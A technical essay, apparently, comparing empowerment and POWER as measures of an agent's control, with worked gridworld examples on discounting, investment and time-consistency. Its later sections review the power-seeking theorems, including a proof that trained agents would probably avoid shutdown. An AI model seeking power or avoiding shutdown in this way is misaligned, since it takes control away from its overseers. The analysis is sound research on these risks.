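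### Counting the options and valuing the best one

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an observer could tell apart, while POWER depends on how good the best outcome is likely to be. The table compares states that differ in how many dead ends they lead to in one step.

| Dead ends to choose from | Empowerment as γ approaches 1 (bits) | POWER with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
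| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | just under 1 |

Doubling the number of options always adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds less and less POWER, because the highest of many uniformly distributed rewards is already close to the maximum of 1.

On both measures, the Corridor's extra step multiplies the value of its choice by γ, so the two places tie when γ equals the value of three options divided by the value of eight. For empowerment, this is 1.58/3, or 0.53. For POWER, the value of a choice is what it adds to the 0.5 that an agent with no influence would get, so they tie at 0.25/0.389, or 0.64. With a million rooms beyond the Lobby, the ties would be at 0.08 and 0.50, and the measures would disagree about which place ranks higher over more than 40% of the range of γ.

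The size and direction of the disagreement depend on the reward prior. If rewards follow a normal distribution, POWER rates the Corridor and the Hall equally at a γ of about 0.59, so at γ = 0.6 it also favours the Corridor. If each state is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the disagreement reverses, and at γ = 0.45 POWER favours the Corridor while empowerment favours the Hall. If rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, both measures rate the two rooms equally at exactly the same γ, because the largest of k Gumbel draws exceeds the mean by an average amount proportional to log k.

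A result in Turner's thesis helps explain when the measures agree. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, POWER in a deterministic world can be at most

(1−γ)(M₁ + γM₂ + γ²M₃ + …)

where Mₜ is the average of the largest of kₜ rewards, and kₜ is the number of states the agent can reach in exactly t steps. Discounted empowerment has a similar upper limit, with log₂ kₜ in place of Mₜ. The Hall and the Corridor reach both limits. Among states that do, one that can reach at least as many states as another at every step never ranks lower on either measure. The measures can disagree only when one state offers more options at some steps and fewer at others.

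### Turner's case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment does, partly because n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and ignores the agent's discount factor, γ. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the definition doesn't determine whether n should be 10 or 11, yet the ten-step corridor scores 0 bits at n = 10 and 3 bits at n = 11. Discounted empowerment largely avoids this problem because it can use the agent's own γ.

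They also object that empowerment ignores control over the states the agent passes through on the way. Besides the world where the score alternates between odd and even n, they illustrate this with a pair of worlds. In a simple version, an agent enters one of two middle rooms and then one of two final rooms, where it stays. In the first world, the left middle room leads only to the left final room, and the right only to the right. In the second, either middle room leads to either final room. If the left middle room and the right final room are each worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the agent can collect both rewards in the second world but only one in the first.

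N-step empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds at every n, because the agent always has two places it could be. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first world and 0.667 in the second. The difference disappears as γ approaches 0, where only the middle room matters, or 1, where only the final room matters. Discounted empowerment doesn't distinguish the worlds either, because an observer sees only the room where the agent stops, so the score is γ bits in both.

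Turner and colleagues concede that measuring influence over the whole path, their suggested fix for the alternating world, might work here too. The first world has two possible paths and the second has four, so the scores would be 1 bit and 2 bits. They still prefer POWER because its definition uses optimal value, which directly measures how well the agent can achieve a goal.

Counting whole paths can also reward control that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this kind of empowerment with a measure based on how likely a person would be to attain each of several goals. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. An assistant can either make the goals reachable or block them and let the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches.

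With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step, including flipping nothing. This gives 512 paths over three steps, or 9 bits. With the goals, there are 13 paths, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at any of the three steps or never reach one. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, leaving the person unable to reach any of the four goals. The horizon is three steps in both cases, so the timescale can't explain the disagreement.

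*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the related criticism that a loss measured in bits doesn't show what a person can still achieve. It also criticises POWER for counting luck as control. If the Lobby always had a reward of 1, the Corridor's POWER at γ = 0.6 would rise from 0.73 to 0.93, although the agent would have no more choice. Giving every state the same reward distribution avoids this problem, but that is still a choice of prior.

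### A conjectured lower bound on POWER

Turner's thesis also conjectures that an agent's t-step empowerment limits how low its POWER can be. For a deterministic environment with a dead end, and independent rewards from one distribution, the conjecture is that at every t

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − w)m + wMₜ, where w = (1−γ)γ^(t−1)

Here m is the average reward of a state. Mₜ is again the average of the largest of kₜ rewards, but kₜ is now 2 to the power of the t-step empowerment. The agent can go to the best of kₜ states at step t and collect an average reward at each of the other steps. The weight w is the share of POWER that comes from the reward at step t.

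This weight is small for distant options. At t = 10, its maximum is 0.039, reached when γ = 0.9. With uniformly distributed rewards, an unlimited choice of states ten steps away would therefore raise the bound by less than 0.02.

Distant options can matter much more for POWER itself than for the bound. The bound counts the chosen state's reward for one step, but an agent in a dead end keeps collecting that reward forever. At γ = 0.6 and t = 2, the bound for the Corridor is 0.59, well below its POWER of 0.73. As γ approaches 1, the bound for every state falls to the average reward, even though patient agents benefit most from distant options.

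The conjecture also needs a stricter condition. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then has to alternate between them forever. It has 1 bit of one-step empowerment, so with uniform rewards and γ = 0.5 the bound would be 0.583. Its POWER is only 0.556, because each visit to the better room forces it to visit the worse one next. Requiring a dead end somewhere in the environment doesn't exclude this case, since adding one that the agent can't reach from the loop changes neither score. The bound holds if the agent can reach its chosen state and continue without ever visiting the options it rejected, as in the Hall and the Corridor.

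### What a bit of empowerment guarantees

Ji and colleagues prove a different lower bound, which also covers noisy worlds. An agent with a set of skills learns its reward function, then picks the skill with the highest expected reward in the state where it stops. The score J is this expected reward averaged over many reward functions. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. With this variance, dividing each state into several smaller ones doesn't change how the returns vary.

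The theorem is that

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

with the mutual information between the skill and the stopping state measured in natural units. In bits, J is at least about 0.34 times the information. If the agent has the skills that achieve its potential empowerment, each bit therefore guarantees at least 0.34 units of average reward.

The proof first shows that an agent that can pick its best skill does at least as well as one that can choose only between a single skill and a random mixture of all the skills. When rewards are normally distributed, the gain from this limited choice is proportional to the distance between the skill's distribution of stopping states and the mixture's. The proof then shows that the stopping state can provide much information about the skill only if these distributions are far apart. High empowerment therefore requires skills with different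 distributions of stopping states, and the agent benefits from choosing among them.

When the skills include every policy, J is nearly the same as POWER. J is then 1−γ times the average optimal value, while POWER uses the factor (1−γ)/γ. The starting state's own reward, which only J includes, averages 0 under this prior, so

J(s₀) = γ × POWER(s₀, γ)

At γ = 0.99 the two differ by 1%. The factor γ is the same for every state, so J and POWER always rank states in the same order under this prior. (Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded rewards, but the formula also works for normal ones.)

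The lower bound is often far below what the agent can get. In the fifteen-state environment at γ = 0.6, the Hall's 0.95 bits guarantee a J of at least 0.33, but the true value is 1.97. In small experiments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound became tighter as actions became more reliable and looser as the number of possible destinations grew.

### Why the guarantee does not rank states

A state can have a higher guaranteed minimum J than another state and still have a lower J. In Ji and colleagues' example, an agent in one state can reliably reach either of two dead ends. In a second state, it can aim for any of three dead ends, but it reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.57 as γ approaches 1), but the second has a higher J.

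This reversal depends on the scaling of the rewards, which have a variance of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If the rewards at all the dead ends came from the same normal distribution, the first state would also have a slightly higher J. But the reversal returns without any rescaling if, among the three dead ends, the agent reaches its target 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With uniform rewards, POWER is then 0.675 for the three dead ends and 0.667 for the two, at every γ. Empowerment is 0.66γ bits for the three and γ bits for the two, so the measures disagree at every timescale.

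Unreliable actions lower empowerment a lot because an observer who finds the agent in a dead end can't be sure the agent was aiming for it. They lower POWER less because the agent still usually gets the best of three rewards instead of the best of two.

The difference can be much larger when states form a continuum, like the positions of a robot arm. Ji and colleagues consider K destinations inside a ball of radius ε, each of which the agent can reach reliably. Its empowerment is γ log₂ K bits, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With a million destinations, a radius of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent has about 18 bits of empowerment, but the expected rewards of its best and worst choices differ by at most 0.018. POWER reflects this small difference only if its prior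 gives nearby states similar rewards. With independent rewards, POWER, like empowerment, counts each tiny movement as a separate option.

Uneven reward priors cause a similar problem even with few states. If the eight rooms beyond the Lobby always had the same reward, the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them. If that reward were uniformly distributed, the Corridor's POWER would be 0.5 at every γ, but its empowerment would be unchanged. Ji and colleagues prove that for any number of skills K, an environment and a prior exist for which empowerment is γ log₂ K bits and J is 0.

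These examples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and the interaction ended after one step. Their goal-based measure ranks these states in the same order as POWER when one randomly chosen outcome has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Its average rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

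A proof in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) helps to locate the source of this disagreement. In its simplest case, the result is that the effective number of outcomes, 2 to the power of the empowerment, is at most the sum

max P(outcome 1) + max P(outcome 2) + …

where each term is the highest probability with which any single action produces that outcome. Dividing the sum by the number of outcomes gives POWER under the same one-outcome prior. If every action had a certain result, both sides would equal the number of reachable outcomes, and the two measures would rank the states identically. The disagreement in these simulations therefore comes entirely from noise.

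## Giving up control now to have more later

A control measure scores one state at a time, but an agent rewarded for control has to choose among whole futures, and some good futures start with a loss of control. A student gives up income and free time to have more choice later, and a company spends its cash on a factory. Whether such an investment is worthwhile depends largely on the accumulation discount, which weights the control an agent holds at different times.

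### When an investment pays

Suppose one plan gives an agent 3 bits of control at every step forever. Another gives it 0 bits for ten steps and 8 bits at every step after that. With an accumulation discount of γ, the totals are

3/(1−γ) and 8γ¹⁰/(1−γ)

so investing wins when γ¹⁰ is greater than 3/8, which means γ above 0.907.

| γ | 3 bits at every step | Ten steps at 0, then 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
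| 0.8 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 724 |

If the agent counts every step equally up to a last step T, its total is 3T without investing and 8(T − 10) with investing, so investing gives the larger total when T is greater than 16.

The length of the wait matters more than the size of the payoff. If the investment led to 16 bits (65,536 options) instead of 8 (256 options), the threshold would fall only from 0.907 to 0.846. If the payoff stayed at 8 bits but the wait were twenty steps instead of ten, the threshold would rise to 0.952.

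### The unit of control

These sums treat 8 bits as worth 8/3 as much as 3 bits. But 8 bits is 256 options and 3 bits is 8, so an agent that counted options would value the later position 32 times as much. The choice of unit doesn't affect which of two states ranks higher, because more bits always means more options, but it matters a lot when an agent adds up scores over time.

Suppose an agent's options grow by 5% for each step it waits. It collects nothing while waiting. Once it stops, its score stays fixed, and it collects that score at every step. If the score is the number of options, each extra step of waiting multiplies the discounted total by 1.05γ. When γ is above 0.952, this factor is greater than 1, so waiting one more step always increases the total. There is then no best plan, because stopping later is always better, but an agent that never stops collects nothing.

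If the score is in bits, the same growth adds a constant 0.07 bits per step. The total after waiting t steps is then proportional to tγ^t, which rises and then falls. At γ = 0.99, waits of 99 and 100 steps tie for best, and the agent has about 130 options by then. With POWER and uniform rewards, each extra option adds less than the one before, and the best wait at γ = 0.99 is about 28 steps. The agent's patience and opportunities are the same in all three cases.

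*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* goes further in this direction. It proposes a goal for an AI that protects people's power and deliberately makes a period of low power hard to offset with high power at another time. For one person, with the parameters for inequality set to 1 for illustration, each step adds a loss of 2^(−b), where b is the person's power in bits. The loss is 1 at 0 bits, 1/8 at 3 bits and 1/256 at 8 bits. Going from 3 bits to 8 lowers the loss by 0.12 per step, while dropping from 3 bits to 0 raises it by 0.875. The ten-step investment is worth making only when γ is above 0.987 or, without discounting, when the horizon is longer than 82 steps.

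### The Depot and the Hub

An agent at a Depot can wait there or move to a Hub. From the Hub, it must enter one of eight dead-end rooms on the next step. Every move succeeds. A greedy agent, which always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest control score, behaves in one of two very different ways depending on the measurement horizon.

| Measure | Depot | Hub | Greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
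| Empowerment, n = 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | goes to the Hub |
| Empowerment, n = 2 or more | 3.32 bits | 3 bits | waits |
| POWER as γ approaches 0 | 2/3 | 8/9 | goes to the Hub |
| POWER at γ = 1 | 9/10 | 8/9 | waits |

At n = 1, the agent can reach two states from the Depot and eight from the Hub. It goes to the Hub, and one step later it is in a dead end with no control. At n = 2, it can reach ten states from the Depot (the Depot itself, the Hub and the eight rooms), so it waits. The comparison is the same at every later step, so it waits forever and never enters the rooms that gave the Depot its high score.

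POWER with uniform rewards follows the same pattern. The Hub scores 8/9 at every γ. From the Depot, the best policy for any goal is either to wait forever or to leave at once for the best room, and averaging the better of the two over all goals gives

POWER(Depot, γ) = 2/3 + γ/9 + 11γ²/90

This passes 8/9 at γ ≈ 0.968, an effective horizon of about 32 steps. Discounted empowerment changes the order at almost the same point, γ ≈ 0.969.

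An agent that plans ahead and adds up its scores can avoid the loss even with the shortest measurement horizon. With 1-step empowerment as the reward, waiting forever gives 1 bit per step, while leaving gives 3 bits once and then nothing. Waiting is better when 1/(1−γ) is greater than 3, which means the accumulation discount γ is above 2/3. The greedy agent gives up its control at n = 1 because it ignores what happens after the Hub. It would choose differently with a longer measurement horizon, or if it added up future scores with a high enough γ.

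### Staying put, and gaining POWER to spend it

The Depot is an example of a general result in Turner's thesis. At γ = 1, if some action is certain to keep the agent where it is, no other action leads to a higher expected POWER. Finite delays don't matter at γ = 1, so the agent's present score already includes all the options it could gain by moving.

Investment therefore does not increase POWER at γ = 1. At γ = 0.5, stepping from the Corridor into the Lobby raises an agent's POWER from 0.69 to 0.89. At γ = 1, its POWER is 0.89 in both places. Similarly, a person who could earn a fortune given enough time is, by this measure at γ = 1, already as powerful as one who has earned it.

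Most agents with other goals don't stay at the Depot. At γ = 1, with rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the Depot is the best of the nine places to settle for only one-ninth of goals. For the rest, the agent should go through the Hub to a room, where its POWER is as low as possible. Turner gives a similar example, in which a policy seeks as much POWER as possible in one state and as little as possible in the next, at every γ. He compares it to a consumer who "earns money in order to spend it".

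For an agent that doesn't know its goal yet, holding on to control makes sense for a limited time. Turner analyses an agent that has a probability p of learning its true reward function at each step. Until then, it does best to act as if each state had a reward of

(average reward of the state) + p/(1−p) × (average optimal value of the state)

with future steps discounted by (1−p)γ instead of γ. The second term is the value of being ready for any goal, and it is closely related to POWER. In this setting the two timescales have separate jobs and neither is arbitrary: γ determines how much the options are worth, and (1−p)γ determines how much it matters to hold them later. If γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the discount for holding options is 0.891, with an effective horizon of 9 steps instead of 100.

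He tested the idea in two small gridworlds, where the agents received their true goal after ten of the twenty steps. One agent pursued its initial goal. The other also received a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a set of random goals. In the first world, where careless movement could push a crate into a corner permanently, the second agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random goals. In the other, where the danger was bumping into a pacing human, the second agent did better for only 493, so the benefit depends on what the agent could lose.

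An agent whose only goal is control waits at the Depot to keep its options open, but it never receives the message that would give it a reason to choose one.

### When a greedy agent can invest

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) studied greedy agents in a three-dimensional block world similar to Minecraft. At each turn, an agent estimated the 15-step empowerment of every state it could reach with one action, then moved to the state with the highest estimate. It estimated empowerment by trying 1,000 random action sequences and counting only the different places where it could end up.

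One agent could dig down but could not climb. It counted the places it could dig to as options, but digging was irreversible and would have lowered its score, so it usually stayed on the nine squares of the top level for all 1,000 turns. The Depot is a smaller example of the same situation. Salge and colleagues point to a proposed alternative called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states the agent could return from. On that measure the Depot would score 0 bits instead of 3.32, because the only such state is the Depot itself.

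In another world, a stream of lava separated an agent from most of the land. The agent picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and walked across. It chose each action by comparing only the states one action away, but the score of each state depended on what the agent could reach from there within 15 steps. Once it held the block, it could reach the far side within that limit. Each stage of the work therefore raised its score, and it never had to accept a lower score now for a higher one later.

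Greedy agents fail when the gain lies beyond the measurement horizon. Salge and colleagues describe cases in which every action would lower the agent's score, so it stays idle even though a much better place is a few steps away. Their random sampling sometimes got agents unstuck by accident.

Whether a plan involves any sacrifice can therefore depend on the measurement horizon. In the ten-step corridor, 1-step empowerment is 0 until the agent reaches the Lobby, so an agent that enters appears to go without control for a long time before gaining 3 bits. With 11-step empowerment, the agent has 3 bits from the moment it enters.

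### Which goals lead an agent to abandon its plans

An agent that wants to invest has to be patient, and it also has to carry out the later part of its plan when the time comes. An agent is time-consistent if the plan that is best by its standards today is still best by its standards tomorrow, assuming it has learned nothing new.

The Depot and the Hub show how a control goal can fail this test. Suppose an agent wants the highest total of 1-step empowerment over the next two steps. Moving to the Hub immediately gives it 3 bits and then 0, and waiting twice gives it 1 and 1. Waiting once and then moving gives it 1 and 3, the highest total, so it plans to do that. But after waiting once, it faces the same choice over a new two-step window and makes the same plan again, so it never leaves. The same happens with a longer window, because the best time to enter the Hub is always the last step.

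| Goal (using 1-step empowerment) | What the agent does at the Depot | Does it keep to its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Most control at step 10 | Waits, then reaches the Hub at step 10 | Yes |
| Most control over the next two steps | Always plans to leave after one more step | No |
| Highest discounted sum, γ = 0.6 | Goes to the Hub at once | Yes |
| Highest discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Waits forever | Yes |

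In this case the broken plan does little harm, because the agent still has 1 bit at every step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example where the agent ends up with no reward at all. At each step it can move right, which gives no reward, or up, which gives a reward of (t+1)/(t+2) after t moves right. Moving up immediately gives 1/2, and moving right once first raises this to 2/3. An agent that counts only the next two steps plans to move right and then up, but it makes the same plan again at every step, so it moves right forever. An agent with γ = 0.99 moves right eight or nine times and then up.

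Lattimore and Hutter also prove exactly when this problem can arise. An agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if the weights it gives to the remaining dates keep the same proportions as it gets older. This holds for a fixed end date, because the remaining dates keep their original weights, but not for a moving window, because a date that had no weight yesterday can have full weight today. Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955 that, among discounts that depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting, with weights of γ^t, is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's proof covers rewards in general, so it applies to control scores when an agent receives them as rewards.

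A time-consistent goal can still lead to endless delay. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers an agent that can collect a single reward. The reward grows the longer the agent waits, but never reaches 1. If the agent doesn't discount and knows which step is last, it should wait until that step to collect. The later the last step is, the longer the agent should wait, and in the limit it never collects the reward.

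An agent's effective horizon can change over time, depending on how it discounts. Hutter describes weights that depend on the date itself, such as 1/k² for step k. An agent with these weights is time-consistent, and its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. It might reject a ten-step investment when it is young and accept an identical one later, without departing from its plan.

An agent that knows its standards will change can do better by predicting its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and prove that a suitable policy exists. At the Depot, an agent with a two-step window should leave now if it expects that it would otherwise keep waiting, since 3 bits is better than 2. If it expects to leave at the next step, it should wait. Its expectations are consistent if its policy is to leave at every second step, so it reaches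 the Hub within two steps.

Such an agent might also give something up to bind itself in advance. A lock that made it leave the Depot after one more step would give it the 4 bits it had planned for. So an agent that wants as much control as possible could have a reason to remove one of its own options.

### Adding up empowerment

Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add empowerment to the Bellman equation, the standard equation of reinforcement learning. The equation defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. Their version replaces the immediate reward with a mixture of ordinary reward and the information that the agent's action carries about the next state. They prove that each state then has exactly one optimal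 value and that repeated updates converge to it.

They use only 1-step empowerment and use the accumulation discount to account for the more distant future. This works well in the Hall and the Corridor. The Hall is worth 1.58 bits, and the Corridor is worth 3γ bits because its 3 bits come one step later. The two therefore tie at the same γ as with discounted empowerment. As γ approaches 0, the method reduces to ordinary 1-step empowerment.

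In a gridworld with two rooms, Leibfried and colleagues found that empowerment was highest in the middle of each room and at the door between them. It was low in corners, at a dead end, and at the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode. So a task can require the agent to go where it has no further control. In simulated robotics, adding empowerment sometimes helped agents learn faster at first but didn't help consistently, and Leibfried and colleagues suggest that the task reward and the empowerment reward may partly conflict.

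Adding up scores with a long measurement horizon creates a different problem, because it counts the same future choice many times. The ten-step corridor and the ordinary Corridor both lead to one choice among eight rooms. With 11-step empowerment and no discounting, an agent in the ten-step corridor collects 3 bits at each of the eleven steps before it enters a room, or 33 bits in total. In the ordinary Corridor it collects 3 bits twice, or 6 in total. An agent rewarded this way prefers the slower route at any accumulation discount above 0. With 1-step empowerment, the agent collects the 3 bits only once, in the Lobby, and prefers the quicker route.

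The other way to avoid choosing an accumulation discount is to use the whole total or the long-run average, but both have problems. Without discounting, 3 bits forever and 8 bits forever both add up to infinity, so the total can't rank the two plans from the start of this section. The average ranks the investment higher, at 8 bits against 3, but the margin would be the same if the wait were a million steps. It also gives the agent no reason to start today rather than next year.

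Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) encountered the first gap in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. They study a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode lets the agent learn whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, and the agent can press buttons to change the digit it shows.

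Empowerment in play mode alternates between 1 bit and 0, depending on whether the last observation comes from the display or the alarm. In inspection mode it is always 0. Any policy with some chance of choosing play has an infinite expected total, even if it inspects 99% of the time, so the total hardly distinguishes between policies. Viteri and colleagues therefore use the long-run average, which is (1−s)/2 bits per step for an agent that inspects with probability s. The agent maximizes this average by never inspecting (s = 0). They prove that the discounted sum gives the same answer for every γ between 0 and 1 and every measurement horizon n.

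In this example, keeping the display is better over any period because learning about the alarm never gives the agent more influence over what it observes.

With the same machine, a very patient agent and an agent with no discounting can have different preferences. If the reward is information about the alarm instead of empowerment, inspecting is best at every γ below 1. But an agent in play mode would eventually hear any alarm that rings, so at γ = 1 the total is 2 bits whatever the agent does, and it no longer prefers inspecting.

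### Rewarding the use of options

The agent at the Depot earns 1 bit per step for a choice that it always makes in the same way. The maximum occupancy principle removes this reward for unused options. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should fill as much of the space of possible future paths as it can. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum

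Σₜ γ^t [αH(action at t) + βH(next state, given the action)]

where H is entropy and α and β set the weight of each kind of variety. A predictable action has zero entropy, so an agent that always waits earns nothing from its freedom to leave. A dead end is worth nothing either, since the agent has only one thing to do there.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the Hub is worth 3 bits, because the agent picks one of the eight rooms at random. The value V of the Depot satisfies

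V = log₂(2^(γV) + 2^(3γ))

and the agent leaves with a probability equal to the second term's share of the sum. In this world, Leibfried and colleagues' formula without ordinary reward gives the same policy, because every action leads to a different state and the next state therefore reveals the action completely.

| γ | Chance of leaving at each step | Average number of steps until it leaves |
|---|---|---|
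| 0.5 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 20 |

The agent always leaves eventually. A more patient agent stays longer because it will soon run out of choices once it leaves. But waiting has value only because the agent occasionally leaves, which makes its waiting unpredictable. Changing γ changes how long the agent keeps its options open, but doesn't cause the sudden switch from leaving to waiting forever.

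Agents of this kind can also give up variety now to have more of it later. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put one in a world of four rooms with a food source in each. Moving used up energy, and the agent could do nothing once its energy ran out. With plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went to the food with little or no variation in its actions. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough randomness in its actions to survive equally long, spent most of its time near one food source. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise suggests that such agents seem to pursue goals because the long-term part of their objective balances the pull towards as much variety as possible at each step.

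The timescale still affects what the agent prefers. In one version of the four-room world, one room moved the agent at random regardless of the action it chose. An agent that valued variety in states as well as in actions (β = 0.3) was attracted to this room at some values of γ and avoided it at others. Random movement provides variety immediately but makes food harder to reach, which puts later variety at risk.

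Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment, by contrast, tends to produce agents whose behaviour varies little. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares a maximum occupancy agent with an empowerment agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agents couldn't tell from a distance whether a source had any food. The maximum occupancy agent often travelled between the two sources, while the empowerment agent mostly stayed around one, where it had more control. This difference fits the Depot example, but part of it could come from mismatched timescales, because the maximum occupancy agent considered an unlimited, discounted future and the empowerment agent looked a fixed number of steps ahead.

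## Whether training gives an AI agent a timescale

In the examples so far, someone had to pick γ before scoring the agent's control. One reply is that a real AI agent already has the right timescale, set by the discount factor its developers used in training. Turner and colleagues assume something similar when they object that n-step empowerment ignores the agent's γ. The reply works only if training with a given γ produces an agent that discounts the future by that γ.

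### What γ and episode length do in training

A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the agent, records its rewards and adjusts its network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The discount factor sets how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later. Episode length is a stricter limit, because rewards after the last step don't count at all. An agent at Start needs twelve steps to reach a room through the ten-step corridor, so in ten-step episodes it would never learn what those rooms are worth, even at γ = 1.

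Developers who want good long-run results may still choose a lower γ, because returns over a long horizon are noisy. If each reward has independent noise with a variance of 1, the return has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ reduces this variance but introduces bias, because the agent learns to neglect late consequences.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, examine when a short horizon is worth the bias it introduces. They start from the discount factor γ above which the best policy stops changing, and bound how much an agent loses by planning with a smaller γ and an imperfect model of its environment. The bounds are tighter when the agent's actions have little effect on which state comes next. If the actions have no effect, 1-step empowerment is zero everywhere and the agent loses nothing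 by using γ = 0. Developers therefore have less reason to train an agent with a long horizon when it has less control.

Partial observability, where the agent can't tell some states apart, also reduces the effect of its actions on what it observes next. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The γ needed for the best policy tended to fall with the number of observations, and γ = 0 was enough when there was only one.

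They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Every agent earned one point for each step it kept the pole up, to a maximum of 500. Without noise, agents trained at γ = 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no γ worked. This is only one simple task, but it separates the goal from the discount factor, because the researchers wanted the highest total and varied γ to find out which value achieved it.

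### From the training setting to the trained agent

After training, the agent's network maps observations to actions, and the discount factor 0.98 need not appear in it. The agent's behaviour during training may not reveal a discount factor either. Suppose developers train an agent only in the Hall, where the best room is worth 0.5. Entering that room is the best policy at every γ above 0, so patient and impatient agents behave identically. The developers then move the agent to Start and tell it that one room beyond the Lobby is worth 1 and all other states are worth 0. The agent should now enter the Hall if its γ is below 0.5 and the Corridor if its γ is above 0.5, but its behaviour in training doesn't show which it will choose.

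Turner came to doubt that his theorems about optimal policies are very relevant to trained agents. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a forum post about the theorems, in which he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward mainly serves to update the network. By the same reasoning, γ is part of the update rule and not a preference about time.

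The theorems are still valid, and part of the mathematics doesn't need optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable parameters, such as the reward for each state. The procedure is retargetable if changing the parameters can redirect its choice. If there are more ways to redirect it towards one set of options than away from it, the procedure chooses that set for most arrangements of the parameters. At γ = 1, for example, the eight rooms beyond the Lobby contain two separate copies of the Hall's three. An agent at Start should therefore choose the Corridor for at least twice as many reordered versions of a reward function as it chooses the Hall for.

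This result also covers agents that learn from experience. It contains no discount factor, but timescale still affects whether an agent is retargetable. If an agent at Start considers only its next reward, swapping the rewards of the rooms can't change its choice.

### What a proof about trained agents assumes

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use the retargetability result to argue that trained agents would probably avoid being shut down. They assume that training gives the agent a reward function as its goal, and that this function is a random choice from all those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that has only seen levels with a coin at the end could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

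The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it has never visited had no effect on its training, so swapping those rewards with one another gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of these goals, where n is the number of states it can reach and revisit often enough.

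"Often enough" means that the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is greater than 1. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, this number is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, only states one step away qualify. At γ = 0.9, states up to 22 steps away do, and at γ = 0.99, states up to 459 steps away. Krakovna and Kramar assume a high discount factor, but an agent with many options nearby would not need a very high one.

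The requirement is this mild partly because the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in a dead end keeps receiving its reward forever. If shutdown worked that way here, the proof would fail at every γ below 1 for states more than one step away.

The proof also assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal with a high enough discount factor γ, and doesn't address whether training would produce one. It further assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, so the result applies only after a large change in circumstances.

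### Language models have no discount factor to look up

An agent built on a language model has no explicit γ when it runs. The model produces text, and software carries out the actions the text describes. Researchers have to infer the agent's timescale from its behaviour.

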